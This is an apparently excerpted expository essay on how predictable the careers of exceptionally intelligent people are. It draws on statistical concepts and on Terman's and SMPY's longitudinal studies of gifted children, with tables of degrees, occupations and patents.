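# How predictable are the life outcomes of exceptionally intelligent people?

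## What it means to predict a life, and how extreme intelligence is measured

Psychologists have tested children's reasoning since the early twentieth century, and a few research teams have followed the highest scorers into middle age. The profoundly gifted are children who score in about the top 1 in 10,000 of their age group in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Writers on the subject often equate that level with an IQ of 160 or more. These children's later lives are evidence on whether much higher intelligence makes a life harder to predict. That question has long mattered to parents and schools, and it now matters to people who wonder whether anyone could forecast what machines more capable than humans would do.

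Two reasonable expectations about very intelligent people conflict. The first is that their lives should vary widely, because someone who could succeed at surgery, tax law, number theory or the cello has more lives to choose from than someone who could succeed at only one of them. The second is that their lives should turn out similarly well. If intelligence is largely skill at getting what one wants, people who learn fast and plan well should reach their goals more reliably, and many people want much the same things, such as a decent income, interesting work and the respect of colleagues.

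Both could be true, because they concern different forecasts.

### Level, direction and acts

Predictions about a person's life can concern level, direction or acts. Level is how much the person will achieve. A teacher whose sixteen-year-old pupil has come top in every exam can be fairly sure that she will do well in her finals. Direction is the field or kind of life the person will choose. The teacher has noticed the pupil reading about telescopes during history lessons and guesses that she will study physics. Acts are particular decisions, ideas or moves. The teacher cannot say which optional question she will pick in the physics paper, or what trick she will use to solve it.

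People who expect the lives of the very able to vary are mostly thinking of the direction their achievement takes, while people who expect those lives to be similar are mostly thinking of its level. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who began the best-known study of gifted children, made the same distinction late in his career. He was convinced that great achievement in almost any field needs high general intelligence, but he wrote that tests of it did not "enable us to predict what direction the achievement will take". Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, quote him with approval and add that tests of more specific abilities, together with measures of interests, can supply some of the missing information. They are critical of "multipotentiality", the idea that gifted people could do anything equally well. They think the idea owes a good deal to easy tests, because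 a seventeen-year-old who gets full marks on everything will look equally good at everything.

### How well anyone can predict an ordinary life

Any measure of how predictable gifted people's lives are needs a comparison, and predictions for people in general have been poor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, nearly all from the years between the child's birth and ninth birthday. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

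The score was the variance explained, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everybody)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three of them describing the mother when the child was born, did almost as well.

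Because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, using up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen models did no better than guessing the average. Household income, with an R² of 0.53, and the teenager's height, with 0.62, were exceptions. The researchers also expected general experiences to be easier to predict than specific ones, because the accidents that decide one grade in one class partly cancel out across many classes. The data weakly supported this. Composite measures built from many questions had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for the rest. This is some reason to expect acts to be harder to predict than levels, whatever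 a person's IQ.

To explain the low accuracy, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, deliberately including many for whom the best model had been badly wrong. They divided the error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises when a model has too few cases to work out the true average for people with a given set of recorded facts, and more cases reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation that remains among people who look identical in the data, and a better algorithm cannot reduce it. Part of it comes from later events. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75 in the term that counted, after he moved his online schooling to the basement and played video games there. Another part comes from coarse measurement.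 A girl they call Hennessey had chosen "not very close", the lowest of four answers, to a question about her mother. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police, but in the data she looked the same as a child whose home was only slightly cold. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25.

These families are not a sample of gifted people, and six years of adolescence differ from thirty years of a career. Still, a predictor that explains a tenth of the differences between people's outcomes is good by the standards of this field.

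### Base rates and entropy

R² measures how much a set of predictors improves a prediction, but not how uncertain the outcome was to begin with. That uncertainty depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the group. About 1 American in 100 earns a doctorate, so predicting "no doctorate" for every American would be right about 99% of the time while explaining none of the variance.

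Entropy puts a number on the starting uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the formula gives 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. At 1 per cent it gives 0.08 bits, and at 90 per cent 0.47. If some talent raises a person's chance of a doctorate from 1 per cent to 50, that person is much more likely to earn one, but the outcome is much harder to predict. If the talent raises the chance further, to 90 per cent, the outcome becomes easier to predict again. Higher ability can therefore make the same outcome less predictable over one part of the ability scale and more predictable over another. Entropy also measures how widely people scatter across several fields. It is then the sum of −p log₂ p over all the fields, so eight equally likely careers carry 3 bits.

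### IQ and the trouble with easy tests

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this shared element the general factor, or g, and place more specific abilities beneath it, chiefly mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning. An IQ score is an estimate of general ability relative to people of the same age. Early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern testers convert a child's rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, or on some tests 16. About 2 people in 100 score above 130. The top 1 in 10,000 begins 3.72 standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 156 if the standard deviation is 15 and 160 if it is 16.

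Ordinary tests cannot rank extremely intelligent children. A test for ten-year-olds contains only so many hard questions, and every child who answers them all reaches the test's ceiling and gets the same score, however much their abilities differ.

The publisher of the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test for children, extended its overall scores to a maximum of 210 in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019). Of the 2,200 children used to set the test's norms, only 16 scored 150 or more on any of its composites, and on the bell curve only one child in 20 million should reach an overall IQ of 180. No publisher can test enough children to find out how a child with an IQ of 180 typically performs, so scores in that range are extrapolated from the results of people with lower scores. In a special sample of 108 highly gifted children supplied by psychologists, the highest overall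 IQ was 162, even on the extended scale.

A better remedy is above-level testing, which the Belin-Blank Center's *Academic Talent Search* describes as giving a younger student a test built for older ones. According to the Davidson Institute's *Discovering highly gifted students*, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth gave several college-level tests, including Columbia University's entrance test, to a child whose earlier score of 187 looked like an underestimate. The modern version began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, when Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Its talent searches invited seventh- and eighth-graders in the top few per cent on routine school tests to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which has a mathematical and a verbal part, each with a top score of 800. The scores of these twelve- and thirteen-year-olds were spread much like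 those of high-school seniors, so the test revealed differences among them that it would have missed had they taken it at seventeen. Even so, Lubinski and Kell report in *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* that among participants who later attended leading graduate schools, the top quarter had averaged 740 in mathematics at thirteen, close enough to the maximum that the score understates the ability of some of them.

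### Where an IQ of 183 comes from

The talent searches produced the most important sample of profoundly gifted people. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, studied 320 people who, before turning thirteen, had scored at least 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT or at least 630 on the verbal part. Each cut marks about the top 1 in 10,000 of the age group in that one ability. The researchers then converted the SAT scores into IQs. For the children whose mathematics far outran their verbal reasoning, the average scores were 729 and 473, and the conversion runs like this:

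| Step | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 729 + 473 | 1,202 | Combined score as a measure of general ability |
| Subtract 800 | 402 | 800 taken as the start of the top 1 per cent |
| Divide by 140.93 | 2.85 | Standard deviation of combined scores in the talent searches |
| Add 2.32 | 5.17 | The top 1 per cent begins 2.32 standard deviations above average |
| Multiply by 16, add 100 | 183 | Conversion to the IQ scale |

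On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 8 million scores at least 5.17 standard deviations above the average. Yet the researchers selected children at the level of 1 in 10,000 on a single ability, which corresponds to an IQ near 160. The whole sample of 320 nevertheless had an average estimated IQ of 186, a level that about one person in 26 million should exceed. Roughly 3.5 million Americans were born in each year around 1970, so the age groups in question should have included at most one such child.

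The weak step is the division. Using 800 as the anchor is reasonable, because it was the average combined score of talent-search children, who stood in about the top 3 per cent, and on a normal curve the average of the top 3 per cent lies close to the start of the top 1 per cent. But 140.93 is the standard deviation among those same children. They differ from one another in general ability far less than the whole population does, yet the formula treats one standard deviation among them as one in the population, worth 16 IQ points. This exaggerates differences in IQ. There may also be more people of extreme ability than a bell curve predicts. Either way, the figure of 183 is an extrapolation. The children it describes are known to have passed a cutoff of about 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or in verbal reasoning, and "IQ 160 or more" is a fair shorthand for that. Finer distinctions, such as between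 an IQ of 170 and one of 190, deserve little trust.

### Narrow groups and long ranges

Studying only the very able creates a statistical problem called range restriction, because a correlation weakens when everyone in the study falls within a narrow band of the predictor. Suppose ability correlates at 0.5 with some measure of success in the whole population, explaining 25 per cent of the variance. If both follow normal curves, the correlation within the top 1 per cent of ability drops to about 0.18, which explains 3 per cent. An extra IQ point still has the same effect on success, but people in this group differ less in IQ, while luck and other factors vary as much as they do in the whole population.

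Lubinski and Benbow stress that the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, but most people in this group are near its lower end, and nine in ten fall short of the top 1 in 1,000. Because they cluster this way, a weak correlation within the group is poor evidence that ability stops mattering above some threshold. Lubinski and Benbow argue that a study looking for a threshold needs a test with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, outcomes rare enough that most gifted people do not attain them, and enough years for careers to develop.

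### Following children forward

Much of what people believe about prodigies comes from life stories. Lubinski and colleagues note that before their own work, the literature on the profoundly gifted was mostly case histories, which suggested vast potential and a higher risk of social and emotional trouble. Both may be true of the people described, but the stories are nearly useless for forecasting because of how their subjects came to writers' attention.

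In a hypothetical group of 10,000 prodigies, 100 become famous, 100 meet some public disaster, and the other 9,800 never have a biography written about them. Someone who reads all 200 biographies will conclude that a prodigy's chance of public disaster is about one in two, when it is one in a hundred. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. Reading more biographies does not help, because the other 9,800 prodigies have none. Showing that most great physicists were brilliant children does not help either, because a forecaster needs to know the share of prodigies who become great physicists, which could be tiny even if most great physicists were prodigies.

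The solution is to choose people by their childhood scores, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then count all of them. The 320 were chosen this way, and *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on them after nearly three decades. Such a study still loses people. At the ten-year follow-up, 80 per cent of the men and 93 per cent of the women replied, and those whose lives had gone badly may have been less inclined to fill in a questionnaire about their careers. But readers know how many people are missing, so they can work out how much those people could change the result, which they can't do with a collection of biographies.

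## Terman's study of Californian children, 1921 onward

Terman's study is the oldest to choose bright children by test score and then track all of them. He began it in 1921, when many teachers and doctors believed that precocious children achieved little as adults, a view summed up in the slogan "early ripe, early rot". Terman thought they were wrong and wanted figures to prove it. Melita Oden later became his research associate, and their book *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) reports the results of the first twenty-five years.

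### How Terman chose the children

Terman's assistants searched the schools of California's larger and medium-sized cities. In grades three to eight, each teacher named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest from the year before. The assistants gave these children a group test. The best scorers then took a short form of the Stanford-Binet, the IQ test Terman had adapted from a French original, and those who did well took the full version. Terman set the entry mark at an IQ of 140 to select children well within the top 1 per cent, though he let in 62 who had scored between 135 and 139.

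This search produced 661 children from a school population of about 160,000. Less systematic searches, which relied on volunteer testers in smaller towns and on group tests in 95 high schools, added 809. Another 58, all siblings of children already in the study, joined in 1927–28. The total was then 1,528, of whom 857 were male.

To see which children the method missed, the assistants tested every pupil in three schools, and Terman and Oden concluded that the teachers' nominations had identified close to 90 per cent of those who qualified. The totals suggest a lower figure, since about 990 of 160,000 children should score above 140 on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16, and the main search found 661, including some below that mark. Keating (1975) also judged the sample too small, and suspected that the search had found too few borderline cases between 140 and 150. Terman and Oden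 guessed that the missing children did less well at school or spoke up less in class. Teachers tended to judge by achievement and overlook age, so the children they named as "youngest in the class" qualified slightly more often than those they named as "brightest".

Terman's assistants did not visit the schools that only Chinese and Japanese children attended, and they mostly stayed out of the countryside. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), the group included two African-Americans, six Japanese-Americans and one American Indian. About four in five of the fathers worked in a profession or in business, and the parents averaged four or five more years of schooling than other Americans of their generation. Some of the children's later success therefore probably came from their families and not from whatever the test measured. Terman's study can't separate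 the two influences, because he did not follow a comparison group from similar homes into adulthood.

Terman lost track of few participants. In 1940 he knew the occupational status of 788 of the 822 men in the group, which means that few could have lost contact because their lives had gone badly. He ran the study until his death in 1956, and his successors continued it. In 2000 about 200 members were still alive and filling in questionnaires.

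### What became of them

Seventy per cent of the men and 67 per cent of the women graduated from college, about eight times the rate for Californians in general. Fifty-three men failed out of college, although nearly half of them finished later. Stanford Magazine gives a final count of 97 PhDs, 57 medical doctors and 92 lawyers. Roughly one member in sixteen earned a PhD, while Terman and Oden put the rate for the general population at one or two in a thousand.

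The men's occupations in 1940, when most were around thirty, compare with those of other Californian men as follows:

| Occupation | Terman's men (%) | All employed men in California (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | 45.4 | 5.7 |
| Semi-professional and higher business | 25.7 | 8.1 |
| Clerical work, skilled trades, retail | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Farming | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Semi-skilled work, minor clerical and business jobs | 6.2 | 31.6 |
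| Slightly skilled work and day labour | 0.7 | 17.8 |

Nearly three in ten of these men had ordinary jobs, such as clerk, salesman or policeman. By the mid-1940s, after the Depression had ended and the war had created a shortage of skilled people, the share had fallen to two in ten.

The high scores made these men's careers easier to predict in one respect and harder in another. Their broad occupational level was easier to guess, since the entropy across the six categories in the table is 1.9 bits for Terman's men and 2.4 for Californian men generally. But it was harder to guess whether they would enter a profession. That was close to a coin toss for one of Terman's men (0.99 bits), whereas the average Californian man almost certainly would not (0.32 bits). It was also hard to predict which profession they would enter. The 329 professional men included 69 lawyers, 55 university or college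 teachers, 49 engineers and 44 physicians, with the rest spread over seven other categories. The entropy of this distribution is 3.1 bits, equivalent to slightly more than eight equally likely careers.

The men in the study earned well. Forty-five per cent of them made $5,000 or more in 1944, compared with 7 per cent of employed American men of all ages. In 1954 the median salary of those in white-collar jobs was $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally.

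By the end of 1945 the group had published about 90 books and 1,500 articles and held more than 100 patents. Two men held nearly half of the patents. Only one of the most successful men had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences, but most members were still in their thirties, and national fame is rare in any group of that age. Terman and Oden read the names of 348 Americans who won Rhodes scholarships to Oxford between 1927 and 1937. They had heard of five, two of them only because they were in Terman's study.

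### The most and least successful men

Every member of the group had scored in roughly the top 1 per cent, so Terman and Oden could ask what else mattered to success. They left out the women, reasoning that nobody had a way to measure success among women, who were then expected to become housewives. Terman, Oden and Barbara Mayer, a vocational counsellor, read the files of 730 men, nearly all aged 25 or over, and rated each man on how far he had used his intellectual ability. They then picked out the most successful 150, the A group, and the least successful 150, the C group.

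| | A group | C group |
|---|---|---|
| Average childhood IQ (Stanford-Binet) | 155 | 150 |
| Average score on an adult intelligence test, 1940 | 112 | 94 |
| Graduated from college | 90% | 37% |
| Worked in a profession, 1940 | 69% | 9% |
| Median monthly earnings, 1940 | $316 | $143 |
| Father graduated from college | 50% | 16% |
| Parents separated or divorced by 1928 | 8% | 16% |
| Said they had definitely chosen their occupation | 75% | 31% |

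The five-point gap in childhood IQ between the A and C groups is small, and the men who had entered the study through a high-school group test differed by less than one point. A rough calculation suggests that these results are compatible with IQ mattering a good deal, although people often cite them as proof that IQ stops mattering once it is high enough. If success follows a bell curve, men in the top fifth stand on average about 2.8 standard deviations above men in the bottom fifth. The two groups were 0.46 standard deviations apart in IQ, measured against the spread among all the boys who took the Stanford-Binet. Dividing 0.46 by 2.8 gives a correlation of about 0.17 between IQ and success, which explains 3 per cent of the variance. Range restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population to almost exactly 0.17 within the top 1 per cent. A correlation that low is little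 help in forecasting which of two very bright boys will do better.

The boys' early schoolwork would not have helped much either, because the future A and C men had nearly the same marks and achievement scores in elementary school and drew apart only in high school. Their homes differed from the start, most of all in the parents' education, and their characters differed a little. In 1922 parents and teachers rated the future A men about half a standard deviation higher than the future C men on forethought, self-confidence, perseverance and the desire to excel, which was about the same as their lead in IQ. By 1928, when the average member was about sixteen, the gap in perseverance and desire to excel had grown to around 0.9 standard deviations among the 134 men with ratings. When Terman and Oden collected ratings again in 1940, wives, parents and the men themselves all described the A men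 as more persevering and more sure of their goals, but these ratings are weaker evidence than the early ones because everyone already knew how the men's careers had gone.

Three things make the contrast between the groups look sharper than it was. The comparison leaves out the 430 men in the middle, which enlarges every difference. The judges also gave weight to academic records, so part of the gap in education follows from how they defined success, as Terman and Oden partly concede. And some of the C men had different goals. Several had chosen undemanding jobs to keep their evenings free, and Terman and Oden thought the distinction between a C and an A was often "little more than a difference in level of aspiration".

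The rankings mostly held during the war, but events that no childhood test could have anticipated greatly changed some people's careers. The share of C men in the top two occupational categories rose from 17 to 38 per cent between 1940 and 1944. One of them, a trained engineer who had struggled to find engineering work, was in demand at a war plant and later opened his own consultancy. One of the most distinguished A men had an emotional crisis, gave up his career and started again in another profession.

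### Children above IQ 170 and above 180

Terman's sample also allows a comparison between very bright children and the brightest. In 1940 it included 47 men and 34 women with childhood IQs of 170 or more. Terman calculated IQ from mental age, which produced more extreme scores than a modern test would. He and Oden doubted that more than 3 children in 10,000 would reach 170, a rarity that corresponds to an IQ of about 151 on a modern scale.

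Among the men, the higher scorers did better. Eighty-five per cent had graduated from college, against 70 per cent of all the men, and 30 per cent had averaged an A there, against 12 per cent. More of them were in professions (62 per cent against 45), and they earned as much as the rest although they were two and a half years younger. Of the 39 old enough to be rated, 13 (a third) were in the A group and 5 (13 per cent) in the C group. If IQ made no difference above 140, about a fifth would be expected in each. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the college results.

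The pattern does not hold among the women. Of the higher scorers, 63 per cent had graduated from college and 30 per cent had full-time jobs, both lower than the figures for the women as a whole. More than half of the higher scorers with jobs did office work. For this generation, a child's sex was a better predictor of career than whether the child's IQ was 145 or 175. IQ was only a loose predictor even among the men, as more than a quarter of the higher scorers had college grades below a B average.

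In *A Follow-up of Subjects Scoring above 180 I.Q*, the psychologist David Henry Feldman (1984) compared the 26 members who scored 180 or more with 26 others drawn at random from the whole sample. Terman's searches covered a quarter of a million children, so the high scorers were about 1 in 10,000, which makes them the profoundly gifted members of the study. On a bell curve, a true IQ of 180 should occur about once in 3.5 million.

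Feldman had about six decades of records, though a quarter of the sample had dropped out by the ninth follow-up. Among men, 74 per cent of those with IQs above 180 were satisfied with how their lives had gone, against 68 per cent of the comparison group. Among women, the figures were 57 and 64 per cent, but they are hard to compare because the first covers only women who had worked, and few in the comparison group had. People usually take Feldman's study to mean that an IQ above 180 adds little to a person's life.

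A sample of 26 is too small to show that. The difference between two percentages in groups of this size has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way, and splitting each group by sex widens it further. The problem is worse for rare achievements. Suppose that 2 per cent of the ordinary members of Terman's study became eminent and 10 per cent of those above 180 did. Groups of 26 would then contain an average of 0.5 and 2.6 eminent people, and about one time in four the higher group would contain at most one, which a researcher could easily mistake for no difference. Feldman had the long follow-up that Lubinski and Benbow ask of anyone looking for a threshold, but too few people for a useful test of rare outcomes. His figures do count against the idea that a score above 180 nearly guarantees a remarkable or miserable life.

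### The two laureates Terman turned away

None of the 1,528 members of Terman's study won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who scored too low on his tests to be included later did. William Shockley shared the physics prize in 1956 for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won it in 1968 for work on subatomic particles. Since the early 1990s, critics have used the story to argue that Terman's method, or intelligence testing in general, failed at its one purpose.

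Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) examined how surprising it was that Terman missed future Nobel laureates. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, they simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for the imperfect reliability of the scores and the relation between IQ and winning a Nobel. They found that Terman was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mostly because so few people win the prize and because his IQ cutoff was so high.

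A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the childhood scores of future laureates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, and there are two of them among the candidates. Everything then depends on their average score, which nobody knows:

| Average childhood IQ of future laureates | Chance that one reaches 140 | Compared with an ordinary child's chance | Chance that Terman misses both |
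|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | 8 times | 91% |
| 130 | 20% | 33 times | 64% |
| 140 | 50% | 80 times | 25% |
| 150 | 80% | 130 times | 4% |

If the average is 130, about 1,040 of the 168,000 children pass, and they include 0.4 future laureates on average. A child who passes then has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of winning a Nobel, compared with about 1 in 105,000 for a child who fails. This fortyfold difference is enormous by the standards of social science, yet Terman would still miss both laureates nearly two times in three.

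Lowering the IQ cutoff would not have been a practical solution. To have an 80 per cent chance of including each of the two laureates, Terman would have had to accept every child with an IQ above 120 and follow almost 18,000 people for half a century. Warne and colleagues likewise found that the changes needed to select one or both men were impractical.

The critics are partly right, though. If future laureates typically scored 150 as children, Terman would have missed both only about one time in twenty-five, so the story is evidence against the view that this kind of genius shows up on an IQ test at age ten. The defence of the test also implies that it is nearly useless for identifying future laureates. A forecaster who predicted that none of the 1,528 children would win a Nobel Prize would have been right about every one. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring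 several abilities, as well as qualities other than ability.

### Terman's help to his subjects

Terman also interfered with the lives he was studying. In 1923 the Los Angeles juvenile authorities were deciding whether to send a fourteen-year-old runaway, Edward Dmytryk, back to a father who beat him with a length of timber. Terman had never met the boy but wrote to say that he was gifted and deserved a break. Dmytryk went to a good foster home and later directed *The Caine Mutiny*. Terman helped several members get into Stanford and other universities, and sent out many letters of recommendation that mentioned the study. When a Japanese-American family in the study feared internment during the war, he wrote to the federal government on their behalf, and they were not interned. The psychologist Albert Hastorf, who later ran the project, told Stanford Magazine that such help was what one would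 expect of a mentor but was bad science.

Belonging to the study may also have changed people. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women said it had altered their lives. Russell Robinson, an aeronautical engineer, used to steady himself during difficult research by remembering that Terman had thought him capable of it. Others complained of pressure to succeed, or thought that being labelled a genius had made them complacent.

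Terman gave much of his help behind the scenes, so nobody can subtract its effect from the results. By the 1940s about 950 members, nearly 70 per cent, had graduated from college. Even if 100 of them owed their degrees entirely to Terman, which seems far too many, the graduation rate without his help would have been a little over 60 per cent, still many times the Californian rate. His help therefore doesn't overturn the broad finding that most of these children did well in school and work.

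Findings about the rarer successes are less secure. Only about thirty members' names have become public, and Dmytryk is one of the best known. With so few famous members, a handful of well-placed letters could account for a noticeable share of them. The comparison of the A and C men is also open to doubt, because professors may write warmer references for students who are already doing well, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Terman was later one of the three judges who decided which men had succeeded.

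## How much the top one in ten thousand achieved

Julian Stanley openly helped the children in his Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), whereas Terman had helped his subjects behind the scenes. According to Nature (2016), the project began with a boy named Joseph Bates, whom Stanley later called "student zero". Bates's college-entrance score was well above what Johns Hopkins required. Stanley could not find a local high school that would teach him advanced mathematics and science, so he persuaded a dean to admit Bates as an undergraduate at thirteen.

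SMPY has since followed more than 5,000 people in five groups. Camilla Benbow joined the project in 1976 and David Lubinski in 1990, and they now direct it, according to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness?* (2022). Most participants scored in about the top 1 per cent. The most select group is the profoundly gifted children described earlier, who took the SAT between 1980 and 1983 and scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning.

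### Three follow-ups

The researchers surveyed the group by mail at about age 23 and online at about 33, then counted their achievements at about 38, partly by searching the web. Lubinski's publication list (Lubinski, 2026) also includes a 2023 paper on exceptional men and women at fifty and an unfinished one on how "intellectually prodigious individuals" benefit their communities. The count at 38 is still the main one for this group.

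At 23, most of the profoundly gifted had not yet established careers. Lubinski and colleagues found that 93 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 12 per cent had a doctorate, and 56 per cent had earned or planned to earn a doctorate. The well-known sample of 320 appears to consist of those who replied, since the percentages in the tables match only if all 320 did. Given the response rates for men and women, the researchers must have approached about 390 people.

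*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports on a survey answered by 380 people at age 33, more than 80 per cent of those approached. About 52 per cent of them had doctorates, counting medical and law degrees, and more than half of these doctorates came from universities ranked in the top ten.

### Results at 38, and a second sample from Duke

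The count at 38 covered the 320 again. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, then repeated the exercise with 259 equally high scorers from the Duke University Talent Identification Program, which ran its own talent searches. Lubinski and Benbow set the two samples side by side:

| Achievement | SMPY, by about 38 (%) | Duke, by about 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44 | 37 |
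| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5 | 16.3 |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24 | 39 |
| At least one patent | 15 | 9 |
| At least one book | 3 | 2 |
| At least one National Science Foundation grant | 6 | 4 |

About 2 per cent of Americans have a doctorate and about 1 per cent have a patent, so both samples far exceeded these rates. Tenure, a permanent academic post, is also rare, and some people who eventually get it do not yet have it at 38.

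The two samples differ in ways that matter for using either percentage as a forecast. SMPY's participants were ahead on most measures. Their lead in doctorates and tenure could be chance, and their lead in patents is a little larger than chance would usually produce. Duke's participants led in publications by 15 percentage points, which is about four times the standard error and almost certainly isn't luck. The two teams may have searched differently or counted different kinds of article. The samples also differed in age. Duke Today's *Researchers Confirm Link Between High Test Scores In Adolescence And Adult Accomplishments* (2016) dates the Duke tests to the 1980s and 1990s, so some participants were still under forty when the team looked them up and had had less time to win tenure.

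The Duke result makes it unlikely that SMPY's group was unusually successful by chance. But it is a weaker check on the method, because SMPY's leaders helped run the Duke study and both samples came from American talent searches. If children who enter talent searches have advantages apart from ability, both samples would share them.

The share with doctorates also fell between SMPY's own follow-ups, from 52 per cent of survey respondents at age 33 to 44 per cent in the count at age 38. Perhaps people without doctorates were less likely to answer the survey, or perhaps the later searches missed some degrees. The share with patents rose only from 14.5 to 15 per cent over those five years.

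The missing responses do not undermine the main finding. At most 475 people received the survey at age 33, and about 199 respondents had doctorates. Even if none of the non-respondents had one, the rate for the whole group would be about 42 per cent.

### Compared with other able people

A fairer comparison is with people in the top 1 per cent, because almost any group of bright children will earn more doctorates than the general population. Lubinski and colleagues collected the figures from three studies of such people:

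| Study of people in the top 1 per cent | Men with doctorates (%) | Women with doctorates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terman, begun in the 1920s | 27 | 4 |
| Project Talent, begun in 1960 | 30 | 5 |
| SMPY's first two groups, recruited in the 1970s | 28 | 24 |
| SMPY's profoundly gifted group, surveyed at 33 | 52 | 54 |

The men's rate in the top 1 per cent hardly changed over half a century, while the women's rate rose about sixfold. A forecast of girls' lives made in the 1970s from Terman's results would have been badly wrong, even with perfectly accurate test scores. A score predicts what someone will achieve only under particular social conditions, and those conditions changed within one generation.

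The researchers also compared the profoundly gifted with 586 students recruited in 1992 from leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. These students had already shown that they could do advanced work and wanted to. More of them than of the profoundly gifted had doctorates by their mid-thirties (78 per cent), and more had patents (27 per cent against 14.5). But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share with tenured or tenure-track posts at the top fifty universities. Among those who had such posts, 21.7 per cent of the profoundly gifted were already full professors, compared with 6.5 per cent of the former graduate students, who were nearly two years older. Almost all of those with incomes above $250,000 were also from the profoundly gifted group.

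This is an impressive result for one test taken at age twelve. The researchers chose these children without knowing anything about their work habits or ambitions, yet the share who reached the top universities was similar to that in a group that had already passed through years of academic selection.

### A few people produced most of the work

Percentages with "at least one" patent or publication hide large differences in output. *Who Rises to the Top?* credits the 320 with more than 1,000 works in the fine arts, 392 scientific and technical articles, 820 software contributions and patents, and over $25 million in research grants. A published summary of the same results gives averages such as 20.6 works of art and $826,000 in grants, and the totals fit these averages only if they leave out everyone who produced nothing. Dividing each total by its average therefore gives a rough count of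 the people responsible:

| Output by 38 | Total | People who produced any | The most productive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine arts | More than 1,000 works | About 50 | One person produced 500 musical productions |
| Software and patents | 820 | About 120 | Three people made 100 software contributions each |
| Research grants | Over $25 million | 31 | Seven people received nearly $20 million, one of them $9 million |

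The articles came from about 60 people. In each of these categories, the typical member of the group had produced nothing at all.

The 320 gifted people made over 1,000 works of art, but one person made about half of them, and about five in six people made none. Those who made any averaged about 20 works, or about 11 without the most prolific person. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what another 320 such children would produce, but the shares with a doctorate or a patent depend much less on one or two exceptional people. The Duke sample is just as uneven, with one person holding 43 patents.

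Lubinski and Benbow also list individual achievements from the two samples. One person was a deputy assistant to an American president, another helped to run an organ-transplant centre serving more than three million people, a third had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court, and a fourth earned more than $100,000 a year as a professional poker player. Lubinski and Benbow argue that so many such careers among 579 people demonstrate extraordinary potential. This is a reasonable claim about the group, because a random sample of 579 Americans would be very unlikely to include even a few of these careers. But the list, like biographies of prodigies, is little help in forecasting because it includes only the most striking cases.

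The same caution applies to famous names. Vanderbilt's article on *Who Rises to the Top?* profiles the mathematician Terence Tao and the economists Susan Athey and Colin Camerer as SMPY members who tested at this level. Camerer, born in 1959, was already too old to be one of the 320 when testing for that group began.

### The people without tenure or patents

Nearly nine in ten of the 320 did not have tenure at 38, and 85 per cent had no patent. Most seem to have had good professional careers that a count of prizes and publications would mostly miss. At 33, about 46 per cent of those surveyed were college teachers, scientists or engineers. Another 14 per cent worked in medicine or law, and many of the rest were executives and administrators. According to the summary of the results at 38, 63 per cent had an advanced degree.

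Lubinski and colleagues also used a broad definition of high achievement at age 33, which required a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a tenure-track post at a top-fifty university. Forty-three per cent of participants met this definition, and many of the others may have met it later.

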